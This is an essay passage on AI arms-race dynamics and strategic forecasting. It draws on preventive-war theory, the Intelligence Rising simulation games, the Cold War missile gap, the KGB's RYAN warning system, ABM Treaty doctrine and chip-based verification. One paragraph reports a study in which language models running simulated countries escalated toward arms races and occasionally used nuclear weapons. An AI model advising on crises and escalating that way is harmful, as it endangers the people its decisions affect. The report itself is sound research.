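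In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made uncertainty central to their explanation of preventive war. They treat a shift in power as the result of a state's choice to invest in arms. If a rival could see the investment clearly and would fight to stop it, the state would usually not invest, and there would be no war. War becomes a danger when the investment is hard to see and the rival would lose more from the shift in power than from a war. The state may then arm in secret, and the rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro see the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as such a mistake.

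Debs and Monteiro's argument supports transparency, but it applies less neatly to AI. A state gives up little when it abandons a secret bomb project, whereas stopping frontier AI research could mean forgoing medicine, software and economic growth, so deterring it would take a stronger threat of attack. Even a rival with a clear view of a data centre would have to judge what the finished model was for. Transparency also carries its own risk. In the race models, two close competitors may cut corners if they see each other clearly, while Debs and Monteiro show why secrecy may lead them to war. A policy that reduces one danger can therefore increase the other, and inspections also reduce military secrecy.

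### Games with people

People do not always behave as they do in mathematical models, so researchers also run role-playing games. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams usually represent the United States, China and two large technology companies. Each team chooses policies and divides its research effort, sometimes in secret, before the facilitator reveals the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though conference games had between 20 and 60.

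Races were common in the games, and the companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. This fits the finding that openness between close competitors can be dangerous. In most games, the governments competed indirectly by backing companies. In "a large minority of games", according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they competed directly, often after nationalising a company or partnering with it.

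Players also cooperated, but usually late and with difficulty. When players portrayed American or Chinese leaders more realistically, races often led to negotiations near the end of the game. These talks usually failed under time pressure, and teams often broke the agreements they reached. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, and the best chances came from trust built over years and agreements with strong verification. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. In other games, the losing side used force to stop the winner from deploying its system, as the preventive-war calculation would predict.

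Teams usually had more information than the rules gave them, because they spied on each other and stole AI models and research secrets. They also broke public promises in private. A company might sign a treaty to do safety research first, then secretly continue to advance its AI. Disclosure is less valuable when rivals expect such deception, because they can't be sure they are seeing the whole programme.

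The games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper from their own recollections. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the frequency of racing partly reflects the rules. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. No in-person game took place in China. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or less than five hours each, which left little time for the trust-building that the facilitators think matters most.

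In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior American officials responding to a crisis caused by advanced AI. The exercises can show how one government might deliberate, including which facts officials ask for first and where they disagree. They are less useful for estimating how often rivals race or cooperate, since that requires people on the other side who make their own choices.

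Researchers have also put five language models in charge of simulated countries (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). All five showed some escalation and tended towards arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models. The results matter to a government that wants AI advice in a crisis, but they are poor evidence of what presidents and generals would do.

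### What the models leave out

The race models treat what each player knows as an assumption, but real governments choose what to reveal. A strong state may display a weapon to discourage a rival, and a weak one may bluff, as Khrushchev did when he said Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States responded by building more missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up, but Soviet leaders had little wish to prove they were behind.

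The players also agree on how decisive the race is and know how hostile the other side feels, while real governments argue about both. Drexler warns in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that rivals can interpret the same uncertainty so differently that one side's hedging looks like aggression to the other. If Washington thinks m is 2 and Beijing thinks it is 10, a disclosure meant to reassure Beijing could persuade it to cut corners.

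Budgets are also fixed in these models, so no state can decide to stay out of the race, although most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. Each state is modeled as a single player with one set of aims, which leaves out cases like the American response to Claude Mythos, which intelligence officers saw as a tool and diplomats as a reason to talk.

A randomised version of *Intelligence Rising* could test part of the theory. Organisers would give every group the same scenario but tell only half of them the rival's exact capability. They would also vary the capability gap, making some races close and others lopsided. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, disclosure should lead players to spend less on safety in close races and more in lopsided ones. Running the game with officials as well as AI researchers would help show whether the result depends on who plays.

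This would take more games than anyone has yet reported. In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, disclosure raised the risk of disaster from 40% to 60%. Organisers would need roughly 95 games in each group to detect a difference that large reliably by counting disasters, and more than 500 to detect the average difference, between 33% and 42%. They could use fewer games if they recorded the safety level each team chose instead of counting disasters, which also depend on a roll of the dice.

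Researchers could test the warning about close races by comparing what developers in real programmes did before and after learning that a rival was close. It would support the warning if a laboratory planned eight weeks of safety tests and cut them to three after a competitor's announcement, while laboratories without a close competitor kept to their schedules. For preventive war, the best evidence would be dated intelligence estimates and the military options leaders requested after reading them. A government that asked for attack plans when the estimated time to a rival's breakthrough fell, and shelved them when it rose, would be behaving much like the lagging state in the calculation.

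## How accurate are strategic forecasts, and what do their errors cause?

Since the start of the nuclear age, governments have estimated when their rivals would have new weapons, and enough of those estimates are now public to compare with what happened.

### A correct forecast that changed little

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago finished a secret report about the bomb they were helping to build. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would be under way by the morning after the United States revealed the weapon. It estimated that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four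 years and draw level in eight to ten.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and two months after the Franck Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years. He doubted that they had enough uranium, but the Franck Report argued that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was bound to find some. It also pointed out that Soviet physicists had understood the basic science since 1940.

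Their other predictions were less accurate. In 1955, the Soviet Union had about 200 nuclear weapons and the United States had about 2,400. The scientists also expected that within ten years one bomb might destroy more than ten square miles of a city, but that estimate was far too low once both countries had hydrogen bombs.

The Franck Report's advice depended on whether an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. If it was, the United States should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If it wasn't, even a demonstration might be a mistake. Without one, rivals would join the race reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork", and the American lead would grow.

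Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck the secretary was out of town. Four days later a panel of scientific advisers, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the report's warnings prescient and says officials ignored them.

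The nuclear arms race might have happened even if Stimson had read the Franck Report carefully. His immediate problem was the war with Japan, and the dangers the report described were years away. The Soviet government already had a small atomic programme and spies inside the American one. The report's prediction of a race was correct, but stopping it would have required an agreement with Moscow, which no American decision about the bomb could guarantee.

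### Five hundred missiles

American officials paid much more attention to a forecast that was badly wrong. In the late 1950s many of them expected the Soviet Union to have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States by the early 1960s. They called this the "missile gap".

It grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and the official estimate for 1956 was that they could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. A history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes how economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noticed that the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently making Bisons in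 batches of five, not ten, as the Air Force had assumed.

The Soviet Union then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the United States produced a new estimate that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. According to the same history, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the Air Force had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number.

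The table lists later forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers, alongside the number of launchers analysts established afterward.

| Date | Main estimate, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Main estimate, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
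| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

The main US estimate of February 1960 put the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 at least 35 times too high. Its text, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), partly explains the error. Analysts had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were building, so they partly worked backwards from how many the Soviets would need to attack American nuclear forces. They warned that the result depended heavily on their assumptions, but still gave a fairly narrow range.

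Analysts were more candid in the next estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, in August 1960. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They set out three possible programmes, producing 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA's director favoured 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

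Each armed service chose a number that suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles for the Air Force, leaving less money for the Army and Navy. But the Army also made a good argument in a footnote. It objected that much of the evidence came from analysts looking for missiles and finding none, and that dismissing this as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

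The more territory reconnaissance photographs cover without showing a launch complex, the stronger the evidence against a missile force. Partial coverage could rule out a huge force long before it could rule out a small one. Suppose the Soviets had scattered ten launch complexes at random and American cameras had covered half the likely territory. The chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand. With only two complexes, the chance of missing both would be one in four.

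There were other clues that the forecast was wrong. American analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they found no sign of work on that scale. The Soviets were also testing fewer missiles than expected. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, said in 1958 that six tests were far too few for the force in the official forecast. He wrongly concluded that the CIA must be missing some tests.

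Better evidence came from satellites and a spy. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, took usable photographs of more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that summer satellites had photographed launch complexes under construction. The next estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the force at 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The actual mid-1963 figure was 91, near the middle of the forecast range.

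According to the September estimate, the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had probably decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts had seen successful tests and assumed that mass deployment would follow.

### American missiles after the gap

Bird and Bird write that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after Sputnik. The Air Force also spread its bombers across more bases and began keeping some in the air. In March 1961 President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and expanded the capacity to make Minuteman missiles.

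The United States eventually built 41 of those submarines and 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy added 22 submarines to the original 19, ordering ten before the September 1961 estimate and approving the other 12 afterwards. The forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1963 had fallen by about three-quarters in nineteen months. If the missile gap had been the main reason for the build-up, plans should have shrunk in autumn 1961, but they kept growing.

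Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave a different reason in a 1967 speech that Weapons and Warfare summarises. He said that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States had to insure itself against that. So the false count contributed to the early rush, and fear of what the Soviets might build later contributed to the final numbers. These causes are hard to separate completely, because a factory enlarged in response to a false alarm has owners and workers who want to keep it busy. Kennedy had also promised to be stronger on defence than Eisenhower and would have found it awkward to reverse course within a year.

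Eisenhower had resisted the alarm. When it began to spread in 1958, he asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide traced the error in the old estimates to assumptions about Soviet factories. After that, Eisenhower was slower to believe a second forecast built on similar reasoning.

RAND's analysts tested whether their conclusions about the danger to American bombers held up with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, but the true number was lower than any of these. After 1958 they received estimates only from the Air Force, and did not know that by August 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles in mid-1961.

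Correcting the error also had a downside. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's. The speech reassured people in Washington, but it exposed Khrushchev's weakness during the crisis over Berlin. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to restore the balance.

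### Estimates that were too low

Albert Wohlstetter (1974), who had been one of RAND's leading strategists during the missile gap, compared forecasts that American defence secretaries had published in the 1960s with the missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union later deployed. In more than 40 of 51 comparisons, even the high end of the American range was too low. This contradicted the belief, held by many critics of military spending by the 1970s, that American analysts always exaggerated the Soviet threat.

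McNamara said in 1965 that there was no sign the Soviets wanted a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. The Soviets passed the American total of 1,054 ICBMs around the end of the decade and continued to about 1,500. Wohlstetter also found that American spending on strategic forces had been falling, which did not fit the idea of two countries driving each other's spending up. In his second article, Wohlstetter (1974) stressed that decisions to develop and deploy weapons take many years to have an effect. A yearly comparison of budgets can therefore match one country's spending with the wrong decision by the other.

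His finding is important, but it depends on the period he chose and what he counted. He started in 1962, which left out the missile gap, the largest overestimate. He also counted launchers and bombers, which left out mistakes about what weapons could do. American planners had prepared for much better missile defences than the Soviets built, and fear of such defences helped justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The magazine printed replies from several people, including Morton Halperin, who had written on arms control with Schelling, and the former official Paul Nitze.

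In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let groups of outsiders review the agency's secret data and write competing estimates. The most famous group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It argued that CIA analysts trusted satellite photographs too much and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B believed that Soviet leaders aimed to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

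Team B was right that counting missiles does not reveal what a government intends to do with them. But it treated missing evidence very differently from how the Army had in 1960. It found no proof that the Soviet Union could detect submarines except by sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a non-acoustic system without anyone noticing. That reasoning makes a fear almost impossible to disprove, and it would apply just as easily to a secret AI breakthrough in submarine detection. Team B also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235.

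A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 criticised the choice of members, because nearly everyone on Pipes's panel already held hawkish views. Somebody had leaked the conclusions to the press soon after the 1976 election. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates had overstated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. Analysts who had underestimated the Soviets in the 1960s seem to have overcorrected, and pressure from Team B may have contributed.

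### The KGB's warning system

Soviet forecasters made a more dangerous kind of error. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and that their first task was to detect a surprise attack. The operation to do this was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Moscow sent KGB officers in Western capitals lists of things to watch, including lights burning late in defence ministries, blood donation campaigns, the movements of senior officials, and contacts between governments and the heads of churches and banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then took the reports as evidence.

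The KGB ran a computer model alongside this work. A board of presidential advisers described it in a secret 1990 review of the period, which the US government declassified in 2015. Soviet specialists fed the computer about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, many of them chosen by studying what had decided the Second World War. The model gave the United States a fixed power score of 100 and calculated a score for the Soviet Union. Its designers considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable, and thought that a score below 40 would mean the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior.

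By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and the Politburo had begun receiving the results monthly. The model may have been right that the Soviet Union was falling behind, since its economy was in serious trouble. But relative power is a poor guide to whether a stronger country intends to attack, and the United States had not attacked when its nuclear lead was much larger. The score's precision may have made an old fear of attack seem better supported than it was.

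Any such system is prone to false alarms because the event it looks for is rare. If the United States prepared an attack in one week out of 10,000, and the warning signs appeared in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of ordinary ones, an attack would be in preparation in only about 0.2% of the weeks with warning signs. These figures are invented, but lights in a ministry are much more likely to be on because of a budget deadline than because of a war. Collecting the same signs in ten capitals helps less than it seems to, because one order from Moscow can make all ten offices report more of them.

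In November 1983 NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed this but did not recommend a matching alert. The 1990 review called his decision fortunate but ill-informed, because he did not know how frightened the Soviets might be. If he had raised the alert, RYAN's officers would have had a real military preparation to report, which Soviet fear had helped cause.

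Historians disagree about how close the 1983 scare came to war. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack, but the 1990 review found their estimates far too confident. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders were not about to strike and that the Soviet warning system RYAN was still at an early stage then. Even if he is right, the case shows how a warning system can increase fear.

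Gordievsky's reports also reached Ronald Reagan. Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet government were genuinely afraid of the United States, and that this made him more eager to meet a Soviet leader. Reagan already knew a great deal about Soviet weapons, and this accurate information had a steadying effect because it was about Soviet fear.

### Forecasts of AI progress

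Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress in AI. The overestimates include the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, although AI now reads some scans very well.

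Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from forecasters competing for prize money. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to rise from about 7% to 13% within a year, but it reached 50%. Scores on a broad exam of academic knowledge also rose faster than they predicted, but accuracy on images altered to fool AI systems rose more slowly.

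In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6% on average. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores.

Forecast dates for human-level AI have also moved earlier. In a large 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. This thirteen-year shift suggests that the answers were not very stable. Neither date has arrived, so it is too early to say the first forecast was wrong.

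People seem to underestimate how fast AI will pass tests and overestimate how soon organisations will use it well. American analysts made a similar mistake about the missile gap when they took successful tests of the first Soviet ICBM as a sign of mass deployment. A planner who relies on test scores may judge a rival's laboratory correctly but overestimate its armed forces, which Scharre thinks are years behind the best available AI.

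Published claims about military AI can mislead rivals in the same way. The historian Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the American air campaign against Iran, and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. He also discusses a forecast, published by Anthropic in May 2026, that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in those restrictions. Officials in Beijing can read the forecast as a measure of how far behind the United States wants China to be.

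### AI systems as forecasters

AI can also make the forecasts. Researchers usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability on the Olympiad question, and the answer was yes, so their score was (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

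ForecastBench is an ongoing test that uses questions about future events so that models can't have memorised the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on it and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). Specialised systems were already closer to the superforecasters. AIA Forecaster equalled them on that test, according to its developers, but did worse than the prices in active prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market prices beat the prices alone.

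By June 2026 Ferguson thought that a system from the company Mantic was about as good as the best human superforecasters. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was that language models would not overtake them until mid-June 2027. Part of the evidence that AI systems match these forecasters comes from the companies that build the systems, so public tests on unresolved questions are a better guide than company announcements.

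The system that scores best on these tests may still be unreliable at forecasting the start of a nuclear war or a rival's secret breakthrough. The tests use hundreds of questions that resolve within weeks or months, while a strategic forecast may cover ten years and an event that has never happened. Suppose one system puts the yearly chance of a surprise attack at 1% and another at 0.1%. Even a century without an attack would barely help show which is right, because the chance of such a century is 37% under the first forecast and 90% under the second.

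Rivals can also deceive an AI forecaster that relies on public text. During the Cold War, its data would have included Khrushchev's boasts but probably not the tail numbers on Bison bombers. AI might help more by searching thousands of satellite images for the construction sites that a real buildup would require, because people could then check the images themselves.

### American forecasting offices

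During the missile gap debate, the armed services supplied many of the estimates that justified their own budgets. The Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to take a more detached view. The office reported to the secretary of defence and had no weapons of its own to buy. Under Andrew Marshall, its director until 2015, it compared American and rival forces over decades. Senator Chuck Grassley and others criticised it for paying outside contractors for research of doubtful value.

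In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the office and reassign its staff, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his priorities. A rebuilt office may produce useful work, but it would be a weaker check on the secretary's existing strategy if its analysts felt obliged to support it. Later that year the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast published every four years. Her office said the draft had not met professional standards and had promoted a political agenda.

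In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress added a body with a narrower purpose. It told the Pentagon to set up, by 1 April 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to study where the most advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and what rivals are doing with it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

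Leaders this senior can act on a forecast, unlike Franck's committee. But they also run the organisation that is trying to adopt AI as fast as possible, so it would be inconvenient for them to find that China was far behind or that the technology was not ready. A committee that lasts less than two years will also disband before it can learn whether its longer-range forecasts were right.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models directly. Ferguson puts its budget at $10 million, less than some senior AI researchers earn. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. That gives officials a month's notice of American capabilities, but much less insight into unreleased Chinese models.

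### Evidence from outside the budget fight

The most useful feature of the forecasts that calmed people was their independent evidence. The tail numbers and satellite photographs did not depend on anyone's theory of Soviet aims, and officials who disagreed about those aims could examine the same evidence. RYAN collected plenty of data, but little of it was independent, because KGB headquarters chose the warning signs and officers knew what it wanted to hear.

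Admitting uncertainty helped less by itself. The August 1960 estimate stated that evidence was lacking, yet each service still picked the programme it preferred. A range has a steadying effect only if it includes the unwelcome possibilities and readers can see why they are included. If RAND's analysts had known how little evidence supported the figure of 500, they might have tested a force of ten.

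Institutional interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not show which way the forecast is wrong. The Army and Navy also had budgets to protect, and they were closer to the truth than the Air Force. Forecasters with no stake can also be badly wrong, as the superforecasters were about the Olympiad.

These judgements come from a handful of famous cases, which people remember because the errors were large. The CIA has declassified many estimates of Soviet forces, and researchers could score the accuracy of every estimate that gave a number and a date. Before checking how each forecast turned out, they would record what evidence the analysts had, how wide a range they gave and who stood to gain from the forecast. If independent evidence matters as much as the missile gap suggests, errors should shrink when new photographs arrive, even in agencies that can win more funding with alarming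 forecasts.

An experiment could separate the influence of institutional interests from that of evidence more clearly than Team B did. An intelligence agency would randomly assign analysts to two groups, give both the same file on Chinese military AI, and tell only one group that its estimate would support a particular budget request. Both groups would give probabilities for events that satellites or public releases could confirm within a year, such as the opening of a large data centre or the release of a model above a stated score. If the first group's forecasts were consistently more alarming and less accurate, the budget request would be the likely cause.

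## Does doctrine agreed between rivals hold?

Satellites let each superpower count the other's missiles, but two governments can agree on a count and still disagree about which weapons are dangerous. Shared doctrine is supposed to settle that disagreement. Its advocates often cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which lasted thirty years and in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defences against each other's missiles. The treaty supports their case only if the two governments kept it because they had come to share a doctrine. Each may have had its own reasons for not building what the treaty banned.

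### From Glassboro to Moscow

In June 1967, in Glassboro, New Jersey, Lyndon Johnson and McNamara argued to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that one side's missile defences provoke the other into building more missiles. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin lost his temper and answered that defence was moral and offence was immoral. He had spoken more calmly in London that February, telling reporters that a defensive system might cost more than an offensive one but that its purpose was to save lives.

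His position was understandable. A surprise attack in 1941 had brought the Soviet Union into a war that killed more than twenty million of its people, and the Americans were asking his government to deliberately leave its cities undefended.

In May 1972 Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon signed a treaty that allowed each country two sites with 100 missile interceptors apiece. A protocol in 1974 cut this to one site. Neither 200 interceptors nor 100 could do much against thousands of warheads, so by signing the treaty Moscow accepted the policy that Kosygin had rejected less than five years earlier.

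Adler credits the American experts who carried the idea abroad. A simpler explanation is that Soviet interests had changed. In 1967 the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow and the United States had deployed none, so a ban would have fallen mainly on the Soviets. In August 1969 an American system called Safeguard narrowly survived a Senate vote. American radars and computers were better, and the Soviets eventually finished only about half of the launchers they had begun around Moscow. A ban would now hold back the United States, which was likely to pull ahead. Once formal talks were under way, the Soviets became keener than the Americans to limit defences, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too.

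A government that had been persuaded would have behaved this way, but so would one worried about Safeguard. Interviews with former Soviet generals, weapons designers and officials are more helpful. John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull conducted them for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The soldiers generally did not think mutual vulnerability was worth preserving. They thought Soviet strength kept the country safe, and they prepared to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed.

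The political leaders were still terrified of such a war. General Andrian Danilevich described an exercise held in 1972, the year of the treaty, in which officers told the leadership that an American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He trembled, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

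Leaders who feel like that may sign limits without believing the theory behind them. Soviet conduct after 1972 also suggests that they did not believe it. The Soviet Union kept thousands of anti-aircraft missiles and a civil defence programme, improved the interceptors around Moscow, and built large, accurate missiles that could threaten American silos. A government convinced that vulnerability kept the peace would have had little need for most of this. But the interviewees were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and the study drew more on soldiers and designers than on the scientists and diplomats whom the Americans had tried to persuade. Most likely, Soviet leaders wanted a bargain because they feared an American lead and nuclear war, and the American theory influenced which bargain they sought.

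### When restraint became expensive

The treaty first came under strain over a Soviet radar. The two sides had agreed to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward, because one deep inland could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft until the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Moscow reportedly chose the site because building on permitted ground farther north would have cost far more. The Americans stayed in the treaty, and the Soviets eventually tore the radar down.

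Ronald Reagan had announced his plan for a space-based missile shield in the same year. Soviet physicists led by Yevgeny Velikhov replied that it would provoke more offensive missiles and cheap countermeasures, which was roughly McNamara's argument at Glassboro. They may well have believed this by then, but it also suited a country that could not afford its own shield.

The United States left the treaty in June 2002 because George W. Bush wanted defences against states such as North Korea. American experts had devised the doctrine, but their government dropped it when it conflicted with that aim. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. In 2018 he unveiled a set of new nuclear weapons and said they were a response to American missile defences. That explanation is what we would expect from the doctrine, although some of the projects had older origins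 and he had other reasons to show them off.

### Warheads that nobody limited

The same negotiations left out missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which many of the same experts considered at least as dangerous. Each of these missiles carries several warheads and can send each one to a different target. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to disarm its rival, twice as many as it has. With three warheads per missile, it needs only 667 and has 333 left over. Both countries then have a reason to fire first, even though neither has built more missiles.

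American experts warned about this in time. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. That spring the American negotiators offered to ban MIRV tests and deployment, but only with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968 and the Soviet Union had not tested any, so each proposal favored the country that made it.

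The United States put its first missiles with three warheads into silos in June 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later. During the 1970s the American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet stock roughly tripled. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

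American officials had justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but the United States kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty sharply limited those defences. The same people supported the doctrine in both cases. It prevailed on interceptors, which neither side badly wanted and both could observe, but failed on MIRVs, where the United States wanted to keep its lead and the Soviet Union meant to catch up.

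### Proof that gives too much away

Visibility accounts for much of the difference. An ABM system needs radars the size of large buildings, which can be photographed by satellite without revealing much else, but nobody can count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone from orbit.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general theory of why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though arming is expensive and an agreement should usually save them money. An agreement needs enough inspection to show that each side is complying, but the same inspection may show a rival where to aim or which forces are weak.

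Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a country gains 2 if it complies, gains 5 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if its rival catches it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 5 − 9d on average, so the country complies only if d is above one third. If each inspection has a 10% chance of finding a violation, at least four are needed to pass that threshold. But each inspection also exposes some of the host's secrets. If the host loses 0.2 each time, four inspections reduce an honest country's gain from 2 to 1.2. If it loses 0.6 each time, the total loss is 2.4, and the honest country is better off refusing the inspections.

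Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein got rid of most of his banned weapons but never gave inspectors the access that would have proved it. He feared that inspectors would help the United States attack him, and American intelligence did use the inspections to gather information about his security forces. The theory is worse at explaining which rivals will find a way around the problem. By 1991 Washington and Moscow had agreed to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design, a method that would have been useful twenty years earlier.

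AI looks like a hard case because a data centre can do civilian and military work at once, so an inspector might have to examine the work itself to know whether it broke a rule. That could expose military plans or let a spy copy a frontier model. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that agreements are least likely for technologies of this kind, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy.

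### Verification built into chips

Some researchers hope hardware could prove compliance without revealing secrets to inspectors. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later check a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that its declared training produced those fingerprints.

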